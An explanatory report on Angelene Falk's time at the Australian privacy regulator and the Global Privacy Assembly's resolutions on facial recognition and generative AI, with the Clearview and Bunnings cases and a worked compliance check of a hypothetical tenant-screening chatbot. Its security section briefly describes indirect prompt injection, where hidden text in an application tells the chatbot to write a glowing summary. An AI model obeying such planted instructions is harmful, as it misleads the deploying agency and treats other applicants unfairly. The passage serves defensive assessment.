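# Angelene Falk and the Global Privacy Assembly resolutions on facial recognition and generative AI

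## Falk's international role and how the Assembly makes a resolution

Angelene Falk is an Australian lawyer who led the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national regulator for privacy and freedom of information, from August 2018 to August 2024. For four of those years she also sat on the committee that runs the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of more than 130 privacy and data protection authorities. The Assembly began in 1979 and was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners until 2019. It meets at least once a year and adopts resolutions, which state positions its members share. The OAIC sponsored the October 2022 resolution on facial recognition but not the October 2023 resolution on generative AI.

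Facial recognition software converts a photographed face into a biometric template, a mathematical representation that a computer can compare with others. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone confirms that its owner is unlocking it. Identification compares an unknown face with a database of many, and it can be done without the person's knowledge. Generative AI systems produce new text, images or sound from patterns in their training material, which often includes personal information.

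### Falk's posts

The Governor-General appointed Falk to the statutory posts of Australian Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner in August 2018 and reappointed her for three more years in August 2021, according to the OAIC's *Annual report 2022-23* (2023). She headed the agency and also decided cases in her own name, so the findings against companies in these years are hers, although her office carried out the investigations.

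According to the OAIC, Falk sat on the Assembly's Executive Committee from October 2018 to October 2022 and chaired its Strategic Direction Sub-Committee from October 2019 to October 2022. A biography from the consumer group ACCAN describes her as the sub-committee's first chair. In an interview for the Australian Financial Review's *The woman at the heart of your data protection* (2023), Falk recalled that she often got up before dawn for this work, as early as 4am, to meet colleagues in other time zones.

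The committee has seven seats, five for elected members and two for the last and next hosts of the annual meeting. It manages the Assembly between meetings and ensures that members' decisions take effect, but it has no special part in writing resolutions. Elected members serve two-year terms and may serve at most two in a row, so Falk had reached the limit when she left. Her term ended at the meeting in Türkiye that adopted the facial recognition resolution. She was on the committee while members considered that resolution, but not during the following year, when they prepared the generative AI resolution.

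The OAIC treated Falk's seat on the Assembly's Executive Committee as part of its own programme. In its international strategy for 2021–22, it set three priorities: protecting Australians' personal information wherever it flows, keeping the country's privacy and information access laws fit for the digital age, and leading in the global privacy community. The office committed to serving on the Executive Committee, chairing the sub-committee, and attending both the Assembly's annual meeting and two meetings a year of the Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities, the regional forum. It also undertook to work with the Assembly's enforcement working group and to consider new agreements with foreign regulators for sharing information and investigating across borders. A branch of the OAIC managed this programme, so it is hard to separate Falk's own work from that of her staff.

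On 10 November 2023 Falk announced that she would not seek another term (Ford, 2023, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region, 1 Dec. 2023*). By then the government had decided to split her two posts. Carly Kind became Privacy Commissioner on 26 February 2024, and Falk stayed on as Information Commissioner until 15 August. Elizabeth Tydd, until then the Freedom of Information Commissioner, succeeded her the next day. Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus (2024) had announced the change in *Appointment of the Australian Information Commissioner*.

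### From mandate to vote

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2024) sets out the steps for making a resolution. Members last amended the article on resolutions in 2018, so the same steps applied in 2022 and 2023.

Working groups do much of the drafting. The closed session, the part of the annual meeting open only to accredited members and observers, creates these groups and sets their mandates. Participation is voluntary, and one or more authorities chair each group. The most relevant groups here are the one on ethics and data protection in AI and the one on enforcement cooperation. Any member can also submit its own text without going through a working group.

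The sponsor sends the draft to the chair of the Executive Committee at least eight weeks before the closed session, so that every member can read it and propose amendments. The rules encourage sponsors to allow more time for complex technical subjects. By the time it is submitted, the draft must have at least four other authorities as co-sponsors, drawn as far as possible from different regions, cultures and legal traditions.

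At the closed session, the sponsor answers questions, and members debate and try to reach consensus. If they fail, a majority of the votes cast decides, not counting abstentions. Each country has one vote, no matter how many regulators it sends. For a year after adoption, the sponsoring member or working group must provide a contact to answer questions about putting the resolution into practice. The rules also encourage members to tell the Secretariat what they have done in their own countries as a result.

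Working groups also report to the closed session. In its 2022 report, the enforcement group said it had grown from 29 to 36 authorities in a year. The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group* (2022) lists the OAIC as an ordinary member, not a co-chair.

### Tracing one authority's contribution

The sponsor list at the head of a resolution is the best evidence of each authority's role, though it is fairly weak. A sponsor put the text forward, while a co-sponsor added its name before the vote and may have drafted much of the text or none of it. An unlisted authority may still have proposed amendments, or may simply have accepted the consensus. Membership of a working group shows only that an authority had the opportunity to contribute.

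The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Joint Statements on Emerging Global Issues* (2020) was sponsored by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, as chair of the Assembly, and the OAIC, as chair of the Strategic Direction Sub-Committee, a post that Falk held. As a result of the resolution, the Assembly changed its rules at the same meeting so that it could issue statements between annual meetings. Members get at least seven days to comment on a draft and then fourteen days to opt out or abstain. If more than a tenth of them do so, the statement cannot carry the Assembly's name.

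Minutes could in principle show who dissented, because any member can ask for dissenting votes to be recorded. But the Global Privacy Assembly's *Closed Session Minutes & Correspondence* has reports for the 43rd meeting, in 2021, and the 45th, but not for the 44th, where members adopted the facial recognition resolution.

### What a resolution can oblige anyone to do

A resolution requires very little of the Assembly's members. The Assembly has no legal status, and its members have recorded that they see no pressing need for it. Its rules provide for possible penalties if an authority fails to pay its membership fee, but not if it ignores a resolution. The only firm duty after adoption is to provide a contact, which falls on whoever submitted the text.

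A resolution imposes no duties on companies, police forces or governments. A business that doesn't follow one breaks the law only if a national law requires the same thing. In Australia that law is the Privacy Act 1988, whose binding rules on handling personal information are called the Australian Privacy Principles. A regulator may still draw on a resolution when it writes guidance or advises its government, but it needs its own statute to stop a company from doing something. The OAIC's main facial recognition case was a long test of how far the Privacy Act extends.

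### The Clearview AI case

Clearview AI is a US company whose tool identifies people from photographs of their faces. Its software copies photographs of faces from public websites and social media, derives a template from each and stores the results. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back similar faces, with links to where they appeared. By 2021 the database held more than three billion images. Some Australian police forces tried the tool between October 2019 and March 2020.

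The OAIC and the UK Information Commissioner's Office announced a joint investigation on 9 July 2020. They worked under a bilateral memorandum and the Assembly's arrangement for cross-border enforcement. The two offices gathered evidence together and then, as the OAIC explained, considered outcomes separately, each under its own country's law.

Falk made her determination on 14 October 2021, and her office published it on 3 November with a summary, the OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy* (2021). She found five breaches and ordered Clearview AI to stop collecting facial images and templates from individuals in Australia and to destroy those it held. She also found the system disproportionate, because the benefits of using the personal information did not outweigh the risk of harm to people's rights. She noted that most people in the database would never be connected with a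 police investigation.

Clearview applied to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for a review. On 8 May 2023 the tribunal held that the Privacy Act applied to the company, but it upheld only part of Falk's findings. *Case study*, by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, goes through the result principle by principle.

| Falk's finding, October 2021 | Tribunal, May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Collected sensitive information without consent (Principle 3.3) | Breach |
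| Lacked reasonable practices, procedures and systems for compliance (1.2) | Breach, as a consequence of the first |
| Collected information by unfair means (3.5) | No breach |
| Did not take reasonable steps to notify people (5.1) | No breach |
| Did not take reasonable steps to ensure that what it disclosed was accurate (10.2) | Not among the principles in issue; no breach found |

The tribunal's finding on consent matters most for facial recognition generally. The tribunal reasoned that a photograph on a public website becomes sensitive information when a company acquires it and uses it for biometric identification. From then on, the company needs consent unless an exception applies. The loss on unfairness mattered to the OAIC because covert scraping had been at the centre of Falk's public criticism.

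The OAIC won on jurisdiction, but on narrower grounds than it had sought. The tribunal held that Clearview carried on business in Australia, even though it had no office, staff or revenue there, because its software repeatedly took images from Australian servers and harvesting images was essential to what it sold. *Ever-expanding jurisdiction* (Smith, Bloch and colleagues, 2023) describes two further arguments that failed. The OAIC had argued that it was enough for Australians to have posted the images, or for a website to have an Australian domain name, even if the server was abroad. The tribunal regarded both as exchanges between two foreign machines, so jurisdiction depended largely on where the server was.

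The tribunal planned a further hearing to settle its orders, but Clearview withdrew before then, on 8 August 2023. As a result, Falk's original determination remains in force, including the findings that the tribunal had not accepted.

Emails that the OAIC released under freedom of information law include a June 2024 estimate of the cost of enforcing the decision in court against Clearview, a foreign company. It would cost $550,000 if Clearview fought the case and $210,000 if it did not, and a judgment could take one to two years if the company took part. Falk, then in her last weeks in office, was asking staff about these figures. On 21 August 2024, six days after Falk's term ended, Kind announced in the OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024) that she was not satisfied that further action was warranted. She did not say whether Clearview had deleted anything.

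At its October 2022 meeting in Türkiye, the Assembly gave the British and Australian regulators its award for dispute resolution and enforcement for their Clearview investigation. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Award entries* page lists two entries in the category. The winning entry presented the case as an example of regulators working together across different legal systems and time zones. That description is accurate, but the award came seven months before the tribunal ruled, and it does not show that the findings were sound or that Clearview complied.

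### Two speeches

Falk spoke about the case a month after the award, on 18 November 2022, to LAWASIA, an association of Asia-Pacific lawyers. In *Plenary address by Australian Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner Angelene Falk*, Falk (2022) asked her audience to imagine sunglasses that could identify every passer-by in real time from images gathered online. She accepted that police might have justified uses for facial recognition, provided someone considered whether the effect on privacy was "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". She said regulators "must recognise the importance of being connected", meaning with consumer, competition and online safety regulators as well as privacy authorities abroad. She did not mention the Assembly or the resolution it had adopted the month before.

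Falk gave the keynote at the Australian Government Solicitor's conference on 31 October 2023, the same month as the generative AI resolution. In the text on the OAIC's website, *Australian Government Solicitor FOI and Privacy Law Conference 2023*, Falk (2023) said government should consider how to strengthen existing frameworks "before a separate regulatory regime specific to AI is considered". She recommended a tool already in use, the privacy impact assessment, which documents a system's privacy risks and how to reduce them, preferably before anyone switches the system on. She also returned to the sunglasses example, this time with a mixed reality headset, to test a proposed Australian rule that any handling of personal information must be fair and reasonable.

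The only cooperation between regulators described in this speech is within Australia, with state and territory counterparts on access to government information. The speech does not mention working with regulators abroad or either resolution. Both texts are scripts prepared for delivery, so Falk may have said more when she spoke. In the scripts, she drew on Australian law and her own cases to argue for safeguards on facial recognition and AI, even within weeks of the Assembly's votes.

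## Checking a facial recognition system against the 2022 resolution

Members of the Assembly first adopted a resolution on facial recognition at an online meeting on 13–15 October 2020, according to Digital Watch's *Global Privacy Assembly adopts resolution on AI and facial recognition technology*. The OAIC and the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which were by then investigating Clearview AI together, sponsored the Assembly's *Resolution on Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), and eleven other authorities co-sponsored it. Members were worried about uses including live identification in public places and matching photographs against databases built from social media, such as Clearview's. They gave the enforcement and AI working groups a year to write principles for the appropriate use of personal information in facial recognition systems.

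A joint sub-group spent two years developing the principles. It did desk research, reviewed the literature, surveyed the Assembly's members and consulted users, developers, lawmakers and civil society. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2022), the principles "set a high bar" because the technology carries significant risks. Members adopted them in Istanbul in October 2022. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada says it adopted the text along with more than 120 other authorities.

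The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Principles and Expectations for the Appropriate Use of Personal Information* (2022) names seven sponsors and sixteen co-sponsors. The sponsors, which submitted the text on behalf of both working groups, are the OAIC, the regulators of the UK, Canada, Ontario, Switzerland and Japan, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The OAIC also helped to start the project and belonged to one of the groups that carried it out, but how much of the text its staff wrote is unknown. The Catalan co-sponsor, APDCAT, credits the initiative to the European Data Protection Supervisor, perhaps only because the Supervisor comes first in an alphabetical list. The resolution names authorities and not people, so it doesn't show what part Falk played.

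### Scope, and a system to test

The resolution covers every use of facial recognition by companies, public bodies and police, and applies to developers and suppliers as well as users. It also covers other analysis of faces, such as using software to infer a person's emotional state. It uses the word "should" in its recommendations, although members noted that many of the recommendations are already law in some countries. The six principles carry equal weight.

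Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, makes a good test case. From 6 November 2018 to 30 November 2021, it ran facial recognition on security cameras in Victoria and New South Wales. The cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, likely hundreds of thousands of people. Software compared each face with a database of people Bunnings had listed as risks, for example because of past crime or violence. If there was no match, the system deleted the face data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*.

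Sources disagree on the number of stores, but 62 is the better figure. Mallesons and the OAIC's *Bunnings determination*, a one-page summary of the case, give 63. Sparke Helmore's *Facial recognition practices found to breach the Privacy Act* gives 62, DLA Piper's *Australia in-store facial recognition tech breached Privacy Act* (2024) gives "at least 62", and the OAIC switched to 62 in July 2026 in *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

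### Lawful basis

A checker has to establish separately whether there is a lawful basis for capturing a person's image and for creating, consulting or changing the reference database, which stores the known faces. At Bunnings, that means checking for a legal ground for scanning shoppers and for keeping the watchlist, though one ground might cover both. A database scraped from social media would fail this test in many countries.

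Consent has to be informed, specific, current, freely given and unambiguous. Members warned that organisations would struggle to show such consent in places open to the public and should not generally rely on implied consent. Bunnings did not ask shoppers for consent and relied on exceptions in the Privacy Act. A specific statute can also provide the legal basis for using facial recognition. South Australia, for example, requires it in venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines, so that staff can keep out barred gamblers.

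### Necessity and proportionality

Under the resolution, an organisation should finish this assessment before it buys, develops or deploys a system, so that money already spent doesn't influence the result. Bunnings did not formally assess the privacy risks in advance, so it did not meet this standard, whatever the merits of its system.

To show that facial recognition is necessary and not just convenient, an organisation needs a clear purpose, evidence that the technology can achieve it, and good grounds for thinking that nothing less intrusive reasonably could. Bunnings had a clear purpose: to spot known offenders as they arrived. The main dispute in the Australian case became whether the system worked well enough and whether guards and ordinary cameras could have done the job.

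To be proportionate, a system's benefits must clearly outweigh the risk of harm to people's rights. The organisation should write down the benefits it expects, decide how to measure them, and set a level below which it will stop using the system. For instance, a retailer could commit to switching its cameras back to ordinary recording if assaults on staff had not fallen by a stated amount within a year. The OAIC's accounts of the Bunnings case mention no such cut-off.

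Identification also requires a clear public interest, and commercial gain alone is generally not enough. Protecting shop staff from violence probably qualifies. Reducing theft is harder to classify because the retailer gains directly from it. The test is easier to meet for verification, provided people have meaningfully consented.

Reasonableness depends on the facts, including what the community expects. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind cited a survey in which only 3% of Australians thought it fair and reasonable for retailers to require biometric information from people using their services.

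### Human rights and notice

Organisations should start by assuming that facial recognition may unduly interfere with privacy. The interference is usually greatest in places open to the public, and it grows when a system tracks people's movements over time. An impact assessment should cover differences in accuracy between demographic groups, the effect on free expression and association, and the views of marginalised groups that the system may particularly affect. An organisation that uses the technology for verification should offer another method if possible, and should not penalise anyone for choosing it. The OAIC's Bunnings investigation concentrated on consent, notice, internal systems and the privacy policy, so it is little help in judging whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than others.

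Organisations should tell people in plain language that a system may scan their faces, preferably before it does so, and what rights they have over the data. Signs alone will not generally be enough. If an organisation uses signs to obtain consent, people should be able to see them before they enter. The signs should say that the cameras do more than record, and mention any other way to get access.

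Bunnings clearly fails this test. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Facial recognition and privacy* quotes the two notices at its entrances. One mentioned only "video surveillance", and the other added that this "may include facial recognition". Even a shopper who read the second notice could not tell whether the store was using facial recognition.

### Accountability and data handling

Wherever reasonable, a trained person should review a match before anyone acts on it, and the person identified should be able to challenge the result. Police should treat a match as a lead, not as proof. The organisation should choose a match threshold that suits the use, audit the system periodically, and train its users about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. Buyers should ask the supplier which groups of people appear in its training and test data, and under what conditions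 it tested the product, because software that works for verification in good light may fail on a moving crowd.

Bunnings staff checked matches, which reduced the risk of confronting the wrong person, but the company did worse on governance. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* reports that Kind found inadequate staff training and no clear policy on handling the data.

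The last principle covers the remaining data protection rules, such as security and accuracy. An organisation should generally delete templates that match nobody immediately, although it may keep a limited number for purposes such as testing if it has a clear legal basis. It should use matched templates only in connection with that match, avoid building a profile of someone's visits, and give people in the database a way to seek removal. Bunnings did well on deletion, since its system discarded non-matching faces almost at once.

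### The Australian rulings

Kind applied the Privacy Act rather than the resolution, as did the tribunal that reviewed her decision and the OAIC's later guidance. The OAIC (2022) opened the investigation on 12 July 2022, after a report by the consumer group CHOICE. Falk was still Privacy Commissioner, and the Assembly's vote was three months away. Kind made her determination on 29 October 2024, and the office published it on 19 November. She ordered Bunnings not to repeat the conduct, to publish a statement about it and, after a year, to destroy the data it still held.

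Bunnings announced the same day that it would seek a review. In Bunnings (2024), managing director Mike Schneider argued that the system had balanced privacy against the need to protect staff, customers and suppliers. The Administrative Review Tribunal, successor to the tribunal that heard Clearview's case, decided the matter on 4 February 2026. The OAIC's July 2026 announcement dates the decision to March, but the office's guidance gives the February date, as does Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on Administrative Tribunal's decision on Bunnings's use*. Kind commented on the ruling on 5 March, which may explain the error.

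The tribunal set aside one of Kind's four findings and upheld the other three, as Pinsent Masons explains.

| Australian Privacy Principle | Kind, 2024 | Tribunal, 2026 | Nearest part of the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3: consent to collect sensitive information, unless an exception applies | Breach | Set aside; exceptions applied | Lawful basis, necessity and proportionality |
| 5.1: reasonable steps to notify people | Breach | Upheld | Transparency |
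| 1.2: practices, procedures and systems for compliance | Breach | Upheld | Advance assessment, accountability |
| 1.3: clear and current privacy policy | Breach | Upheld | Transparency |

Kind and the tribunal used the same three factors to decide whether Bunnings needed consent: whether the system was suitable, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether its use was proportionate. But they weighed the evidence differently. Kind pointed out that the system could recognise only repeat offenders, who were a small part of the threat, and that a face mask could defeat it. She gave great weight to the number of people Bunnings had scanned without their knowledge.

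The tribunal accepted that known offenders were a minority but found that removing them early reduced violent incidents. Staff in a Bunnings store faced threats or abuse at least every two to three days. The stores were large, had several entrances, allowed vehicles inside, and sold axes and drills that an offender could use as weapons. The tribunal thought no other security measure could identify repeat offenders as effectively as facial recognition. Rapid deletion and good security limited the intrusion enough to make it proportionate.

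In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, Kind said that she had not appealed and that retailers should not take the ruling as "a green light". The office then revised its guidance in *Facial Recognition Technology*, dated 29 July 2026, which uses Bunnings as a case study but warns that Bunnings stores are unusual. Under the guidance, a retailer with many premises should consider whether the threat and the layout differ between them, rather than extend one assessment to the whole chain. Notices must state that facial recognition is in use and why. The tribunal is due to hear a second case, on the retailer Kmart's use of the technology, in early 2027.

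The Australian rules and the resolution both call for an assessment in advance, treat signs as weak evidence of consent, and favour immediate deletion of non-matching faces. Both also require a system to have a lawful basis, however briefly it holds a face. The tribunal confirmed that holding a face in a computer's memory for even a few milliseconds amounts to collection.

The resolution and Australian law differ most on necessity. Under the resolution, an organisation should show that facial recognition is necessary. Under the Australian exceptions, it needs only a reasonable belief that collecting the data is necessary. Dowdle draws this distinction in *Facial recognition and privacy law in Australia*. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* attributes much of the tribunal's more permissive result to this test, because the tribunal had only to find that Bunnings' belief was "reasonably open"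 to it. The Australian standard for proportionality also seems lower. The tribunal was satisfied that the intrusion was not disproportionate to the benefits, whereas under the resolution the benefits should clearly outweigh the harm. Although the OAIC advises retailers to quantify the benefits and keep reviewing them, it doesn't ask them to set a cut-off in advance.

Bunnings would fail a check against the resolution on notice and advance assessment, as it did under Australian law. It has a respectable case on necessity, given the tribunal's findings about the alternatives. Its case on proportionality is less certain, because the tribunal did not have to decide whether the benefits *clearly* outweighed the harm.

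### The dispute over bans

The resolution does not call for a ban on any use of facial recognition, but it records that several authorities, including every data protection authority in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), have proposed banning the recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces. Many have also called for a ban on other facial analysis, such as inferring emotions. According to the annex, organisations "should be aware of" these proposals. If an organisation's own regulator has determined that a use can never be proportionate, the organisation should take that into account before proceeding.

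The French, Dutch and Norwegian authorities co-sponsored the resolution, although they belong to the group that proposed the ban on recognition in public spaces. The wording looks like a compromise that let them support common safeguards without giving up their position. Leaving out a ban also made practical sense because the annex is addressed to organisations that build, supply or use the technology, and it expressly excludes the role of governments and regulators, who would have to impose one.

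Supporters of a ban can argue that safeguards don't solve the basic problem in a public place, where people can't easily refuse a scan. The prospect of being identified may discourage someone from attending a protest even if the system deletes their facial image within milliseconds. Case-by-case control is also slow. Bunnings scanned shoppers for three years, and the tribunal ruled more than four years after the scanning stopped.

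The argument for conditional use is that the risks and benefits vary too much for a single rule. Members accepted in 2020 that the technology could improve security and public safety, and that different uses need different safeguards. A ban in all publicly accessible spaces would have stopped Bunnings from using a system that the tribunal found made its stores safer. Monash University's article warns that the ruling could encourage much wider surveillance, while LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful* stresses that the ruling depended heavily on Bunnings' circumstances. Even if LSJ is right about the law, conditional use depends on organisations assessing themselves properly before they switch a system on, which Bunnings did not do.

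### The promised review

Members resolved to promote the principles during 2022–23, to review how developers and users applied them in practice, and to hear back from the two working groups at the next annual meeting.

The principles did reach other public bodies. State Records of South Australia's *Facial recognition technology* advises the state's agencies to consider them. The International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) builds on the Assembly's work with recommendations for policymakers and users. The OAIC's 2026 guidance lists the resolution as its only international resource.

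There is much less evidence of the review. The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2023) includes in its summary of the year's achievements a confidential session on 2 February 2023 about the UK regulator's investigation of PimEyes, a facial recognition company, but no review of how anyone had applied the principles. The group's 2022 work plan included an item to "promote principles and review industry application", but the version in the 2023 report omits facial recognition.

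The enforcement group did follow up a cybersecurity resolution from the same meeting. It set up a sub-group of 16 members, including the OAIC, then surveyed the Assembly, received 46 responses and held a session on the results. The AI working group shared responsibility for the facial recognition review and may have done some of it, but the enforcement group seems to have focused on other work.

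## Checking a generative AI system against the 2023 resolution

The OAIC belonged to the Global Privacy Assembly's AI working group when the group decided to propose a resolution on generative AI. The *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) lists it as a member that July, along with the New South Wales and Queensland regulators. The Assembly adopted the *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) on 20 October. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which co-chaired the working group with the French regulator, the CNIL, sponsored it. The nineteen co-sponsors included the British, Canadian, Japanese and Korean regulators but no Australian regulator. The OAIC's reason for not co-sponsoring is not public.

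Members worried that companies were releasing generative AI with too little prior assessment and collecting personal data indiscriminately from public sources. They held that existing privacy law covered these systems. The resolution applies nine principles to developers, who build a system; providers, who put it on the market; and deployers, who use it in their own services.

The 2023 resolution often uses "must", where the facial recognition principles set out what organisations "should" do. For example, a developer must establish that a system is legal and safe before launching it. The resolution still isn't binding, and some duties apply only where national law provides for them. But the wording helps anyone checking a system, because a system that doesn't meet a "must" fails the resolution, while one that doesn't meet a "should" needs a good explanation.

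### A chatbot to test

Suppose a Sydney firm copies 20 million public web pages, including pages from news sites, hobby forums and staff directories, and trains a chatbot on them. In one forum post, a named woman describes her diabetes. The firm sells the chatbot to a letting agency, which uses it to answer tenants' questions and summarise rental applications for its staff. The firm is the developer and provider, and the agency is the deployer.

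The impact assessment appears mainly under the seventh principle, privacy by design, but a checker should ask for it first. The firm must complete one before it uses personal data for training. An assessment done after the firm has copied everything does not meet this requirement. Both businesses should repeat the assessment at every stage of the system's life. A major change in function counts as a stage, so letting the chatbot accept photographs would call for a new assessment. The default settings should also protect privacy, for example by keeping tenants' conversations out of future training unless the tenants agree.

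### Legal basis and purpose

Where national law requires a legal basis, the firm and the agency must identify one at the outset for each of four uses of personal data:

- collecting the web pages
- training, validating and testing the model
- handling what tenants type into the chatbot
- generating content, such as an answer about a named person

Under the resolution, a legal basis is necessary even when a page is public. Which basis is enough depends on national law, so the resolution doesn't specify one. It also doesn't define "safe", so two firms could run very different tests before launch and both say they had complied.

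Under the second principle, the firm must have a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose. It must not use the data in ways that are incompatible with that purpose or that people wouldn't reasonably expect. The woman with diabetes probably expected other patients to read her post, not a software company to train a commercial product on it. It is harder to say whether "training a chatbot" is a specific purpose, because customers may use a general chatbot for tasks its developer never considered.

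The same principle forbids developing or operating a system with considerable potential to cause unfair or discriminatory treatment. The letting agency therefore needs to know whether the chatbot's summaries are less favourable to some groups of applicants than to others.

### The training data

Data minimisation means using only the personal data that the purpose requires. Copying 20 million pages with no filter would fail this test. Members were concerned partly because a model's answers can reproduce personal information from its training data. Removing names and contact details first would help, though the firm would still have to justify whatever remained. Under this principle, developers should also try to reduce energy use for environmental reasons, partly by relying on less data.

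For accuracy, the firm must review and filter its data to exclude false or misleading information. Taken literally, this is nearly impossible, because nobody can check every statement on 20 million pages. It is more useful to check whether the firm recorded its sources, filtered inputs and outputs, and monitored the chatbot's answers after release. Members recognised that even a model trained on good data may produce false statements, known as hallucinations, but they set no acceptable error rate. The firm must also avoid unsupported claims about accuracy, and a checker can test this by comparing the firm's advertising with its test results.

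### Transparency and security

The agency, as deployer, must explain how, when and why personal data was used to train the chatbot, which it can do only if the firm supplies the facts. The firm must tell the agency about privacy risks and how it manages them, and it should document the sources, licences and filtering of its datasets. If the firm said only that the data came from "publicly available sources", the agency could not give this explanation. Both businesses must also make clear to applicants that the summaries help staff choose tenants.

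The security principle names two kinds of attack. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the system reads. An applicant might include invisible text telling the chatbot to write a glowing summary. In a model inversion attack, someone extracts personal data that the model learned in training, such as the forum post. A checker can ask whether specialists have tried both attacks on the chatbot and what happened. Security measures must be "effective", but the resolution doesn't state how much resistance a system needs. Both businesses should also assess how people might misuse the system, for example to write phishing messages.

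### Individual rights

People must be able to learn that a system is using their personal data. Where national law provides for it, they must also be able to see the data, correct it, have it erased, and avoid automated decisions that significantly affect them. The right to avoid automated decisions may not apply here because the agency's staff make the final choice of tenant, but that defence would be weak if they simply followed the summaries.

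The resolution doesn't make clear what counts as erasing someone's data from a trained model. If the woman asks the firm to erase her post, it can delete the page from its dataset, but the model has already learned from the page, and no single part of the model corresponds to her post. The firm could train a new model without the page, which may be very expensive. It could filter the chatbot's answers to leave out any mention of her, although an attacker might still extract the information. Or it could try "unlearning", altering the model to remove the effect of particular data. In October 2024 Otorepec, writing as an OAIC director, said in her article *Can personal information be used to develop or train a generative AI* that unlearning did not yet appear to be a robust solution. A checker therefore has to record which steps the firm takes and turn to national law to decide whether they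 count as erasure.

### Accountability

Both businesses must be able to show that they comply and must make clear who is responsible for what. Before launch, they should document how the model works, what data went into it and how it may affect privacy. They should also let outside auditors examine the model and test its answers for errors and bias. The resolution does not specify who is qualified to do this, how often they should do it or whether anyone should publish the results.

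Regulators are still working out their own capacity to audit AI systems. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a plan to compare members' experience of this. By July 2025 the British, German federal and Kenyan regulators had agreed to take part, but nobody had volunteered to lead, and the group postponed the work.

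### Australian law and the OAIC's guidance

Falk's former office, the OAIC, published its *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models* on 21 October 2024, two months after she left. Carly Kind presented it in the OAIC's *New AI guidance makes privacy compliance easier for business*, along with a companion guide for businesses that use commercial AI products. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *OAIC’s Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia*, the OAIC had first given advice on AI and the Privacy Act a month earlier, in a paper from a forum of Australian regulators.

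The guidance explains five of the Australian Privacy Principles to developers. The Privacy Act generally covers organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million, including foreign companies that carry on business in Australia. If the Sydney firm is that large, it has to comply with the Act when it trains its system on public pages, just as it needs a legal basis under the resolution.

Australian law treats the diabetes post more strictly than the resolution does. Health information is sensitive, so the firm generally needs the woman's consent to collect it. If the firm collected the post by accident, it will generally have to delete the post from the dataset. Many photographs raise the same problem. Otorepec noted that Australia has no "legitimate interests" ground, which in Europe can allow an organisation to use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people.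 A training dataset that is lawful in France may therefore be unlawful in Australia.

The OAIC also warned that web scraping may be a covert and therefore unfair way to collect information. That remains debatable, because the tribunal in the Clearview case had rejected Falk's finding of unfair collection the year before.

Suppose the agency also gives the firm its old emails from tenants to improve the chatbot. Unless the tenants consented or another exception applied, the agency would have to show that they would reasonably expect this use and that it was related to the original purpose. The OAIC thinks reasonable expectation will often be difficult to establish. For doubtful cases, it recommends consent "and/or" an opt-out in one passage and both in another, so it is unclear whether an opt-out alone is enough.

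The guidance is less strict than the resolution in other respects. The firm has to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy that match the risk, rather than exclude all false information. In its checklist, the OAIC suggests that developers consider a general notice if they have scraped data and cannot notify people individually. The resolution doesn't address this problem.

From 10 December 2026, as Min explains in *The ADM moment*, Australian privacy policies must describe how software uses personal information to make significant decisions about people or to play a substantial part in them. If the Act covers the letting agency, its use of summaries might well fall under this duty. The resolution also requires the agency to tell the applicants themselves about the practice, not just mention it in a policy.

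Otorepec listed British, French and Canadian work among the overseas guidance her office had considered. She did not mention the Assembly's resolution, although the regulators of all three countries had co-sponsored it.

### The 2024 survey

In 2024 the AI working group asked its members what they were doing about generative AI and how they were carrying out the resolution. Sixteen of the group's approximately 40 members answered. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* does not list the OAIC as a respondent. It does not list the European Data Protection Supervisor or the French and British regulators either, although it describes work by all three.

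Regulators mostly issued guidance. Canada's federal, provincial and territorial regulators jointly published principles for generative AI in December 2023. Korea's documents covered all nine principles in the resolution, and New Zealand's guidance covered all but individual rights. The clearest sign of direct influence was in Kenya, where the regulator was advising organisations to follow the resolution itself.

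Some regulators had also taken action against companies. Several European authorities, the Canadian federal regulator and three provincial regulators were investigating ChatGPT. Korea had fined OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, 3.6 million won (about €2,400) for failing to report a data breach. In March 2024, after inspecting six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, the Korean regulator recommended better protection for personal data in training sets. Some respondents added that most of the AI complaints they received concerned facial recognition, not generative AI.

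Much of this work predates the resolution, so it can't be a result of it. Hong Kong's original AI guidance dates from 2021. Guernsey, Japan, New Zealand and Korea issued guidance between May and September 2023, and Japan sent OpenAI a formal notice that June. The survey shows that regulators were active and that their guidance often addressed the same topics as the nine principles. Because fewer than half of the authorities replied, and those that did described their own work, the survey can't show how typical the respondents were or whether any company changed its system.

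Although the OAIC was absent from the survey, it issued its own guidance that October and took the lead on a new resolution a year later.

### The OAIC's resolution on training data

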